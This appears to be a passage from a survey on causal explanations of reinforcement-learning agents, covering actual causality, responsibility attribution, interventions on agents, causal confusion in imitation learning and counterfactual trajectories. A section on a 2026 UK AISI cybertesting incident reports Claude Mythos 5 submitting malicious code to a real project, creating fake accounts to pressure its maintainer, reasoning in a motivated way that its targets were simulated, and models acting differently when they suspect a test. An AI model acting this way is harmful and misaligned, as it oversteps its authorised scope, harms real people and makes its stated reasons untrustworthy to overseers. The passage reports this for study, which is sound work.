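An exact search quickly requires too much computation. For a single feature out of eight, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 contingencies if the other features have two values each, and 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, if they have twenty. The program must also check every part of each contingency. When the variables are rewards or transition probabilities, it must solve a new planning problem for every imagined setting.

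Nashed and colleagues' main remedy is to sample contingencies at random. Sampling never produces a false cause, because a score rises above zero only when the program finds a contingency that meets the definition. But it can miss causes. The chance of a miss after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ, where ρ is the score before it is divided by the number of values. For the low battery in the storm example, with the corridor on the list, ρ is 0.125, so the chance of a miss after 20 samples could be as high as 7%. Causes with backups are the easiest to miss because their scores are low.

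Rewards and probabilities can take infinitely many values, so the program has to restrict them to a finite set. It can reduce the computation further by varying a general rule instead of many separate numbers. If a robot on a grid slips sideways with the same probability everywhere, that probability determines the whole transition table. The search then takes exponentially less computation, but the program can't test, for example, whether the robot avoided a square because that square alone was slippery.

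The Bellman equation creates a different problem because it is circular. A delivery robot's depot is valuable because parcels go from there to the store, and being at the store is valuable partly because the robot can return to the depot for another parcel. The search for causes needs a graph without loops. If the task ends after a fixed number of steps, one can make a separate copy of each state for each step, and Nashed and colleagues prove that this preserves the causal relationships. For tasks without a fixed end they remove arrows:

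1. Label each state with the smallest number of actions needed to reach it from the present one.
2. Delete the states that are more than h actions away.
3. Keep an arrow between two states only if it runs from the more distant one to the nearer one.

For a robot at the depot, this keeps the arrow from the store's value to the depot's and removes the arrow back. The explanation can then no longer include the robot's reason for delivering quickly, which is to return for the next parcel. The procedure would also hide the fault in the grid world, where the repair point was valuable because the robot could stay there and repair itself again. Showing this fault requires an arrow from a state's value to itself, or to the value of a state equally far away or farther, and step 3 deletes all such arrows.

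Beam search is a shortcut for long horizons. It looks ahead step by step and keeps only the few most influential future states. It measures influence by how much a state contributes to the present value, so it does not use the formal definition of a cause. At (5,3), with the rewards of the second row, it selects goal 1, even though going left leads to goal 2 more often. Goal 1 contributes 0.4 × 80 = 32 points, which is only slightly larger in magnitude than goal 2's contribution of 0.6 × (−50) = −30.

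*Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a system that needs only a probabilistic model that predicts future states, not a fixed causal graph. CEMA samples alternative worlds from that model and compares them to rank the causes of a decision.

### Which definition of a cause?

Halpern and Pearl published their first definition in 2001 and a revised one, given above, in 2005. The original required testing only the whole contingency, not its parts, so the wet floor would have counted as a cause of the detour.

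The choice between the original and revised versions affects how features are scored. Nashed and colleagues used both versions to score the state features in 60 random states from each of four environments. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.80 in a highway driving simulator, 0.74 in LunarLander, 0.66 in blackjack and 0.39 in Taxi. In LunarLander and Taxi, the original version agreed more with Shapley values than with the revised version. Shapley values are a standard measure that averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features. The comparison can't establish which method is right, because there was no list of true causes to check the scores against.

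Halpern's later version (2015) is simpler. A contingency may hold variables only at the values they actually had, on the idea that only what happened in the actual situation should matter.

This changes the answer in the storm example. With the warning held at "on", changing the battery makes no difference, so neither the battery nor the warning is a cause alone, and the smallest cause is the pair. Both are still parts of a cause, which is close to what people mean when they call each of them a cause, and an explanation would mention both anyway. This is a reply to the objection that each should count as a cause because each was sufficient to make the robot recharge. The older measure of responsibility also divides the credit equally between them under either definition.

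The case is different when one sufficient cause takes effect before the other. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, retell Halpern's story of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, although his rock would have shattered it a moment later if she hadn't thrown hers.

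Halpern's later definition gives this answer if the model has variables for which rock hit the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit it and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Taking away Billy's throw never saves the bottle, so his throw is not a cause. But if the model has variables only for the two throws and the bottle, the definition treats both throws the same way.

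The feature graph has this weakness. Suppose the robot's program checks the battery first, finds it low and recharges without reading the storm warning. The low battery is then the cause, and the warning, like Billy's rock, is not. A graph that goes from the features through the state to the action has no variable recording which check triggered the recharging, so it represents the battery and the warning in the same way. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to model the steps inside the program.

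The philosopher Sander Beckers, who proposed the condition on coarse models with Halpern, defines causes in terms of sufficiency. Roughly, a fact is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of facts that is sufficient for the event, and if some alternative to it would not have produced the event by the same route. On this definition, the low battery and the storm warning are each a cause alone, which many people will find more natural than a joint cause. But a set of facts is sufficient only if the event follows whatever values the other variables take, and nobody can check that exhaustively for a network with many inputs.

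### The poison and the antidote

All these examples involve a single choice. In a sequence of choices, changing one also changes what later decision makers see. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) argue in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the standard definitions handle this badly.

In the main example, a bodyguard puts an antidote into either the victim's water or the victim's wine. An assassin watches and then poisons the other drink. The antidote works only in the drink that contains the poison. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies.

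The assassin's action is clearly a cause. Under Halpern's later definition, the bodyguard's action is also a cause. The analyst may hold the poison in the wine, where it actually was, and the victim would then have lived if the antidote had been in the wine too. Triantafyllou and colleagues find this counter-intuitive because the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. If the antidote had gone into the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water.

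Halpern's usual reply to such cases is to rank imagined worlds by how normal they are and ignore the abnormal ones. A world in which the assassin sees the antidote in the wine and poisons the wine anyway is abnormal. But every world in which the victim survives has the poison and the antidote in the same drink. Excluding those worlds leaves no cause of death, not even the poisoning.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose to look at what each agent knew when it acted, which they call its information state. Their definition starts from a minimal set of actions which, if set differently, would have prevented the event. It then divides the set in two:

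- An action belongs to the cause if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the imagined case.
- An action belongs to the contingency if the agent would have had different information.

A is the set of actions in the cause, and W is the set in the contingency. Setting A to a′ and W to w′ must make φ false, and no smaller subset of A and W combined may be enough to do so. Changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so any set that also includes the bodyguard's action is not minimal, and the bodyguard's action no longer counts as a cause. Beckers's definition should also rule it out, because if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin's response would also have led to the victim's death.

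The division by information matters in another of the paper's examples. An assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water and always does so unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons the water at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Saving the victim requires preventing the poisoning at both times. Under the but-for test, the cause is therefore an odd combination of poisoning the water the first time and not poisoning it the second. Under the amended definition, only the first is a cause. The second is a contingency, because without the first poisoning the assassin would have found the water clean.

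The amendment does not handle every case of this kind. Triantafyllou and colleagues open their paper with an example in which an assassin poisons the victim's coffee only after seeing the bodyguard add an antidote, and the victim survives. Intuitively, the antidote didn't save the victim's life, since without it there would have been no poison. But no change to a single action would have killed the victim. The smallest fatal change is to remove the antidote and keep the poison. In that case the bodyguard would have had the same information but the assassin would not, so the amended definition still counts the antidote as a cause of survival, with the poison as its contingency. Getting the intuitive answer seems to require Halpern's ranking of normal and abnormal worlds after all, which Triantafyllou and colleagues say can be added to their definition.

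### Responsibility among several agents

When several agents contribute to an outcome, the Chockler–Halpern measure, adapted to agents, can be used to calculate how responsible each one is. For each actual cause and its contingency, the number of the agent's actions in the cause is divided by the total number of actions in the cause and contingency combined. The agent's degree of responsibility is the highest of these ratios.

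This measure assigns less responsibility to an agent who would have persisted in wrongdoing. An assassin who would have poisoned the water only once has a responsibility of 1, while one who would have tried again has a responsibility of 1/2, because the second attempt adds an action to the contingency. Triantafyllou and colleagues subtract the agent's own contingency actions from the total, so the persistent assassin also gets 1 / (1 + 1 − 1) = 1.

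They also average over all the causes, where the older measure takes only the highest figure, so the result depends on how the causes are weighted. In one card game, four players in two teams of two bid cards for a series of prizes. After a five-round game ended in a draw, the program looked for the causes of one team's failure to win. It found nine causes, and 19 combinations of a cause and a way it could have changed the result. The older measure gave one player a responsibility of 1 and the team-mate 1/2. Giving every cause equal weight made the two equally responsible, but counting each combination separately made the team-mate nearly twice as responsible as the first player, because the team-mate had more ways to change the result.

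Triantafyllou and colleagues then compared the definitions in 250 games of four to eight rounds. In at least half of the six-round games, Halpern's later definition counted two or more of the team's 12 actions as part of a cause when the agents would have had different information in the imagined case. The but-for definition did this for three or more actions. Correcting for this and for causes that were not minimal changed the agents' combined responsibility by at most 50% to 112% in any game, depending on the measure. The tests count departures from principles that the amended definition was designed to satisfy, so they show that the definitions often disagree but not that the amended one is correct.

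All of these calculations assume that the analyst knows every equation and every noise value in the game. Triantafyllou and Radanovic drop the assumption about noise values. Their program samples noise values that fit the recorded actions, searches for causes under each sample within a fixed computing budget, and averages the resulting responsibilities. It nearly always came closer to the exact answer than simpler searches did. But when the recorded actions didn't narrow down the noise values enough, even unlimited computing might not produce a good approximation.

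## Experiments on the agent itself

Working out the actual causes of a decision requires an equation for every step from the situation to the action, and nobody has a readable set of these equations for a large neural network. If an analyst can run the agent, a more direct method is to change one thing in its input, memory or training, keep everything else the same, and see whether its behaviour changes. This works even on a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are hidden.

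### Testing a proposed causal model

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes how to run such experiments in a simulator. All randomness in the simulator comes from a seed, the number that starts its random number generator. With the seed fixed, the agent and its environment behave identically in every run, so together they form a structural causal model with the seed as its noise. The analyst can rewind a run, change something and let it continue.

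That model is far too detailed to read, so the analyst proposes a small one:

1. Watch the agent, try a few changes and decide which variables might matter.
2. Draw a causal graph of these variables and estimate its probabilities from many runs, including runs with interventions.
3. Use the model to answer questions about the agent, and check the answers in the simulator.

In one example, an agent walks to a T-shaped junction and turns left or right to find a pill, which gives a reward. Agent A trained only in mazes that had a sand floor when the pill was on the left and a grass floor when it was on the right. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes like those A trained in, both agents find the pill at least 98.7% of the time, so an observer cannot tell from these mazes whether each agent follows the pill or the floor.

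In the proposed graph, the pill's location and the floor both affect the agent's turn, and a hidden common cause makes the two vary together. To separate their effects, the analyst moves the pill at random and leaves the floor alone. For agent A, the adjustment formula then gives a 0.536 probability of going left when the analyst puts the pill on the left. On sand with the pill on the left, A goes left with probability 0.996. If the two floors are equally common, its probability x of going left on grass must satisfy 0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × x = 0.536, so x is about 0.08. A therefore nearly always turns the wrong way when the pill is on the left and the floor is grass. The analyst could not get this number from a log of ordinary runs, because that combination never occurs in them.

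| Query | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the analyst puts the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the analyst puts the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the analyst lays the floor that A associates with left | 0.996 | 0.515 |

(The published table calls the floor in the last row grass, although A's training paired sand with left, so the labels are probably swapped.)

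Moving the pill shows that something else guides agent A, but not what that is. The analyst had only one other candidate to test here, but Déletang and colleagues point out that finding the real factor can be much harder than discovering that the intended one has little effect.

### Intervening halfway through a run

Changing something in the middle of a run can also show the route by which a cause affects the decision. In another maze, a tile at the start indicates which way the agent should turn at the end, and the agent can see only one square around itself. Two agents, one with internal memory and one without, both end up on the correct side at least 97.7% of the time. The agent without memory does this by walking along the wall on the correct side, so that its position stores the information.

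Déletang and colleagues pushed both agents to the opposite wall partway along. The agent with memory still reached the correct end 99.6% of the time. The other agent reached it in 10.7% of runs after one kind of tile and in 0.4% after the other.

Two explanations can also fit the observations equally well. Suppose a red and a blue agent always step left or right at the same moment. One chooses at random and the other copies it, with a mismatch about 10% of the time. From observation alone, either is equally likely to be the leader. The analyst then pushes red to the left. Blue still goes right half the time if it is the leader, but only 10% of the time if it is the copier. So if blue goes right, it is the leader with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83, close to the published 0.823. If blue goes left, the probability falls only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36. Blue would have to follow red on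 three such pushes to bring it down to 0.15.

Without a simulator, an analyst who has seen a single run must rely on what similar agents do. Déletang and colleagues imagine an unknown agent that takes a red pill from the room whose gate is open, and ask what it would have taken from the other room. They assume the agent is equally likely to have been trained to collect red pills or green ones, and calculate a probability of 0.992 that it would have taken the red pill there too. An analyst without a suitable population of agents for comparison could not give a meaningful probability.

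### Saliency maps and moved tunnels

Two studies from 2019 had already shown why explanations need such tests. The first concerns saliency maps, which are heatmaps marking the parts of a picture to which a network's output is most sensitive. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents based on these maps. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

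Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim about Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map lights up around it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the map should also light up around a tunnel in a different place. The researchers used a version of the game whose state they could edit, and mirrored the bricks in one test and the bricks, ball and paddle in another. The bright area did not follow the tunnel in either test.

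This is good evidence against using the map to support the claim. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent aims, because the comparison concerns the map and not where the ball goes. An agent that always tunnels on the same side might have learned to aim only there. Counting how often it hits the ball into a moved tunnel would test its aim directly.

Many saliency maps come from experiments in which a program blurs or masks some pixels and records how the network's output changes. Atrey and colleagues call these changes to the pixels distortions because they alter the image without altering the game, and may produce an image that the game never could. It is unclear how a network should respond to such an image, so they recommend changing the game state and using the image the game then renders.

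A realistic change can still alter too much at once, which causality researchers call a "fat-hand" intervention. If an analyst pushes a crate into the delivery robot's corridor and the crate also hides the charging station, the robot's action could change because of the crate or because the station is hidden. The new situation may also be unfamiliar to the agent. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect rewards only in the southern quarter of a room. It succeeded there 98.6% of the time, but only 23% of the time when they moved the reward to the northern quarter. That drop shows that the skill does not carry over, but it is little evidence of how the agent finds rewards in the south.

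### Imitators that confuse cause and effect

The second study, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), is about imitation learning, in which a program learns a policy by copying an expert's recorded actions. It gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that receives images of the dashboard can predict braking from the light, although the light is an effect of braking. When this network drives, it brakes only if the light is already on. A network trained with the dashboard masked out has to use pedestrians as the cue for braking instead, and it drives well.

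They produced this failure deliberately in two control tasks and three Atari games by giving imitators the expert's previous action as an extra input. A comparison group had identical networks and the same demonstrations, but not that input. Both groups predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations kept out of training. When they acted for themselves, the imitators with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the comparison group or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the comparison group but played worse.

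De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in published results on simulated driving. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's driving better than one without them, but it drove only about half as far (144.92 against 268.95) and averaged more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The collision counts varied a lot between tests, so the difference in distance is more striking.

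An analyst who fits a surrogate model to an agent's log can make the same mistake. The prediction scores for action influence models, decision trees and CausalXRL all come from situations that the agent's own policy produced. In those situations, a surrogate would score well even if it relied on something that, like the dashboard light, accompanies the agent's action but doesn't cause it.

De Haan and colleagues correct an imitator by training one network to work with any subset of its inputs. Each of the 2^n subsets of n inputs is a hypothesis about what the expert responds to. The program then chooses between the hypotheses by asking the expert what to do in states where they predict different actions, or by trying them out and comparing rewards. The car example has four hypotheses: the pedestrian, the light, both or neither. A car that relies on the light alone never begins to brake, so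 a few drives would rule out that hypothesis.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects that these demonstrations used simplified tasks with a deliberately added misleading input. Its method deals only with the case where the previous action misleads the imitator, and needs no trial runs during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state instead, which requires neither further questions to an expert nor a reward function. They apply this to two simple control tasks.

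*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls causal confusion a continuing risk, because each form of it has needed its own remedy or burdensome questions to the expert. It also notes a rival explanation for an imitator's failures, covariate shift, in which the imitator's own actions lead it into situations that the demonstrations did not cover. For the car, turning on the dashboard light by hand on a familiar stretch of road would help distinguish the two explanations. If the car brakes, the light is at least one cause of the braking.

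### Replaying an incident

Large language models trained partly by reinforcement learning now work as agents that issue commands, read the results and continue for hundreds of steps. Such an agent's situation consists mostly of text, so an analyst can change a few sentences and rerun the episode.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran experiments of this kind after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge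 of the project. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Mythos 5 had described its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. The obvious hypothesis was that Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer because it could not tell from the information it had whether the maintainer was real.

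Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this hypothesis by changing what the agent remembered. In long tasks, the system periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, which then serves as the agent's memory. The test went as follows:

1. Take the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, and replace wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated.
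2. Add up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer is a real person outside the exercise.
3. Let the agent continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access invents the results of its commands.
4. Separately, give the agent the same summary and ask whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it is within the scope of the exercise.

They ran 25 trials with each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, or 225 per model. The clarifications changed the answers. With about four of them, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. The attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16, the agent continued in 25 trials out of 25. (A true rate of 89% would produce that result about one time in twenty, and "continued" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.)

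Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the number to 3 out of 25. So the agent's behaviour did depend on the summary, and far more on this section than on the facts that gave a reason not to attack. The section also included a reminder that the people were real and an instruction to undo earlier actions, so the experiment doesn't show which part changed the behaviour.

The replays also do not show what Mythos 5 would have done if it had known from the start that the maintainer was real. In every replay, the summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so the clarifications had to stop a plan already under way, which may be harder than preventing one. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that instructions about scope would usually come from the user or the system's operator, not from a summary of the agent's own work.

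They also ran the replay on other models. Six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But the result depends on the question asked. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

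They also placed eight models in 100 different simulated exercises to test whether the behaviour was specific to this incident. The table gives the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver (%) | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
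| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

These figures show how common the behaviour is in such exercises, but they are weaker evidence about its causes because the scenarios differ in many ways at once. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher with more room.

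### The agent's stated reasons

Language-model agents usually write out their reasoning before they act, but the replays give several reasons to be cautious about treating this text as the cause of the action.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often relied on bad arguments. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant. It inferred that the maintainer must be a simulated persona, but many human programmers use such assistants. In 12% of its answers, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its world was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors came only from carelessness, some should have favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

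In the 25 trials with all 16 clarifications, the investigators asked the agent their questions after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. But a separate model, which judged only the results of the agent's commands, rated them as evidence against any connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 trials, as neutral in six and as evidence for a connection in one.

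Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the agent's wish to finish the task shapes its conclusion. The timing fits this account better than one in which the agent attacks because it has already concluded that the maintainer is simulated. But the agent's answers to an investigator may differ from what guides it while it works. The experiments changed the facts in the summary but not the agent's reasoning. One could test whether the reasoning matters by editing it mid-run, for instance by replacing "presumably staged" with "a real person", and letting the agent continue.

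Writing about possible harm did not reliably stop the models from attacking. In the 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra mentioned possible real-world consequences in 99% of the runs in which it attacked, and Mythos 5 did so in 40% of its own attacking runs.

Some developers show only a summary of the agent's reasoning, written by a second model. Between 15% and 45% of the replays with summarised reasoning, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues think the refusals came from the summarising model. If so, an analyst who read only the summaries would attribute objections to the agent that it never made.

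A false statement can also have an ordinary source, such as the agent's instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after their instructions had wrongly told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. The instruction is an obvious candidate for the cause in these cases, and one could test this by replaying the runs without it.

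Stated reasons are still useful as hypotheses. If practical obstacles are what stops GPT-5.5 from attacking, removing them in the simulator should raise its attack rate above zero. Removing them should make little difference for models that cite harm or scope. Järviniemi and colleagues did not run this test, but they also infer that models which cite obstacles might attack more often where attacking is easier.

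### Suspected tests and combined changes

If an agent suspects it is in an experiment, that suspicion may change its behavior and distort the results in either direction. The agent may attack more freely than it would in real use if it thinks its targets are simulated, or hold back if it thinks its own conduct is being tested.

Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it targeted were simulated, but it considered whether its command results were simulated in only 9% of the replays. It considered whether it was in a test of its conduct in only 2% of the 100-scenario runs used to study its reasoning. When the investigators asked it about the purpose of the exercise, 45% of its answers identified such a test, so it may have suspected one without mentioning it in its written reasoning. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its command results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it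 out of their main replay comparison. Anthropic's newer models attack much less than Mythos 5 but also suspect a test of their conduct much more often, so the investigators can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause when another would produce the same behavior without it, as with the delivery robot's low battery and storm warning. Adding all 16 clarifications at once avoids this problem for the facts they cover. It works less well for models whose attack rate fell only partway, because the published rates average over random selections of clarifications and do not show which ones mattered. Testing every selection could require 2^16 = 65,536 versions of the summary, or about 1.6 million trials at 25 per version.

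The drop from 25 attacks to 3 is a clean result, but several mechanisms could explain it. The agent may give instructions more weight than facts, it may have learned to stop at a prominent warning, or it may take the warning as a sign of a test. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets the agent finish its task, whether or not the evidence supports that reasoning, but they had no access to the details of the training. A direct test would be to train two versions of a model that differ only in whether training favoured such reasoning, and then run both through the same replay.

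## What would have happened had the agent acted differently

An analyst with a simulator can rewind a run, change an action and watch what follows. Nobody can do this with a patient's treatment or a failed delivery. In such cases the analyst has one recorded run and a table of transition probabilities, and must calculate how the run would have gone after different actions. The result is a counterfactual trajectory, a version of the run in which the agent acts differently but the random factors stay the same.

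Counterfactual trajectories explain why a run ended as it did, but not why the agent chose its actions, because the analyst sets the alternative actions without using the agent's policy.

These explanations also use hindsight, so a better alternative does not prove that the agent made a mistake. Suppose the corridor is blocked on one trip in ten and a detour takes much longer. The delivery robot is right to go straight, but whenever it gets stuck, the best counterfactual trajectory has it take the detour.

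### Changing a few recorded actions

*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) searches for the best result the agent could have had by changing at most k of its recorded actions. The limit keeps the explanation close to what happened. A therapist, for example, can learn much more from changes to two sessions out of twenty than from a completely different course of treatment.

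The method works as follows:

1. At each step of the run, infer the noise from the recorded state, action and next state.
2. Apply this noise to every other state and action at the same step. This gives an updated probability of each next state, had the agent been in state s and taken action a.
3. Add a counter to the state, recording how many actions have changed so far.
4. Find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that never make more than k changes.

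Applying Pearl's three-step calculation to every moment of the run produces a counterfactual decision process. Its transition probabilities vary from moment to moment because chance affected each moment differently. If the agent keeps its recorded actions, every transition repeats with certainty, so the imagined run matches the real one until the agent first acts differently.

A dynamic programme, which solves a long problem by working backwards from its last step, carries out the search. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward from the last r steps, starting in state s with c changes still allowed. If a is the recorded action at that step and P the updated probabilities, then

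h(s, r, c) = max { R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r−1, c), max over b ≠ a of [R(s, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, b) h(s′, r−1, c−1)] }

The program compares keeping the recorded action, which saves the change for later, with using one change now. Suppose the recorded action is to go straight, two steps remain and one change is left. Going straight and saving the change has an expected reward of 6. A detour loses 1 point, then leads with probability 0.9 to a state worth 10 and otherwise to one worth nothing. Its expected reward is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the program selects the detour.

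Computation grows in proportion to n²mTk, for n states, m actions, T steps and at most k changed actions. With 5 states, 11 actions, 20 steps and at most three changes, this product is 16,500. Checking every possible sequence individually would require going through about 1.16 million of them.

The answer is a policy rather than a single list of actions because the record only partly determines the noise. The program may recommend one change if the imagined run reaches a certain state and another if it doesn't. In simulated tests by Tsirtsis and colleagues, the number of distinct explanations rose rapidly with k when the process was very random, so they suggest keeping k low then.

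All of this depends on step 2, which requires a rule for what the same luck would have produced after a different action, and a table of transition probabilities doesn't contain one.

### Two models that agree on every experiment

Suppose the delivery robot can reach a store by a north corridor or a south corridor, and each choice succeeds half the time. The noise U is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here are two structural causal models of the trip:

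- **Shared luck.** Both corridors work if U < 0.5, and neither works otherwise. This would be true if the only obstacle were the store's door, which is open on half of all trips.
- **Opposite luck.** The north corridor works if U < 0.5, and the south corridor works otherwise. This would be true if a cleaner's cart always stood in one of the two corridors.

An engineer can send the robot north a thousand times, send it south a thousand times, or toss a coin before each trip. In each case, the two models predict the same success rates. The counterfactual question is whether the south corridor would have worked on a particular trip when the robot went north and failed.

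| Model | North succeeds | South succeeds | South would have worked after north failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Separate, independent luck for each corridor | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite luck | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Mixing the first and last models in different proportions can give any answer from 0% to 100%. The counterfactual is therefore not identifiable, and recording more trips of the same kind will not change that.

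Recording more about each trip might show what would have happened had the agent acted differently. If the log included the cart's position and the door's state, no randomness would remain, and the answer would follow. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that in a fully deterministic model, the results of experiments fix all the counterfactuals. But the analyst has to know which variables to record.

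Rerunning a simulator with the same seed gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on how the programmer used the random numbers. One programmer might let the robot through either corridor when the number is below 0.5, while another might keep that rule for the north corridor and reverse it for the south. Their simulators would predict real deliveries equally well but give opposite answers about whether the other corridor would have worked on the failed trip. This matters when the simulator stands in for a real building, but not when the question is about an agent inside the simulator, as in the maze experiments of Déletang and colleagues.

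*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that the corridor problem is typical. Its causal hierarchy theorem concerns the three rungs of seeing, doing and imagining. For almost all structural causal models, the facts on one rung do not determine all the facts on the rung above. Exceptions exist, such as deterministic models, but a model drawn at random has zero probability of being one. So even someone who knew the result of every possible experiment would normally be unable to answer some counterfactual questions.

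Some counterfactual questions can still be answered, exactly or approximately, despite the theorem. If the south corridor always worked, it would have worked on the failed trip too. Suppose instead that it fails on 10% of all trips and the north corridor fails on 50%. Even if all the south failures fell on trips when north also failed, south would fail on only a fifth of the trips when north failed. So the south corridor would have worked on the failed trip with a probability of at least 80%.

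Once the equations are known, it is simple to calculate answers to counterfactual questions that experiments can't answer directly. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug with which 25% of patients would survive if everyone took it and 40% if nobody did. They calculate that 2.2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. No trial could measure this directly, because it would have to give the drug to people who had already died without it.

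None of this affects which policy to choose, because a policy's expected return depends only on the transition probabilities, which are the same in all three corridor models. The models differ only in what they imply would have happened in a particular run, which people ask about after an accident.

### The Gumbel-max model

To get a single answer, an analyst has to choose how noise produces outcomes. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a choice that Tsirtsis and colleagues also use. Every possible next state j gets a score, and the highest score wins:

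next state = the j with the largest log P(j | s, a) + g_j

The noise g_j equals −log(−log u_j), where u_j is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This noise has a Gumbel distribution, which means each state j is chosen with exactly the probability P(j | s, a). The model can therefore reproduce any transition table.

To compute a counterfactual, the program draws many sets of noise and keeps those that produce the recorded state. It then swaps in the log-probabilities for the alternative action and counts how often each state results.

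Oberst and Sontag wanted to avoid the strange answers that simpler models can give. In their example, four outcomes have these probabilities:

| Outcome | Action taken | Alternative action | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (occurred) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

A simple model lays the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the one where a random number lands. Outcome 2 occurred, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, outcome 1 disappears and the others shift down to fill the gap, which puts outcome 3 in that range. The model therefore implies that outcome 3 would have occurred, even though the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Laying the outcomes out in the order 1, 2, 4, 3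 gives outcome 4 instead, and both orders fit every experiment.

A condition called counterfactual stability excludes the first answer. If outcome i occurred with probability p_i, and the alternative action gives it probability p′_i, then a different outcome j could have occurred instead only if

p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i

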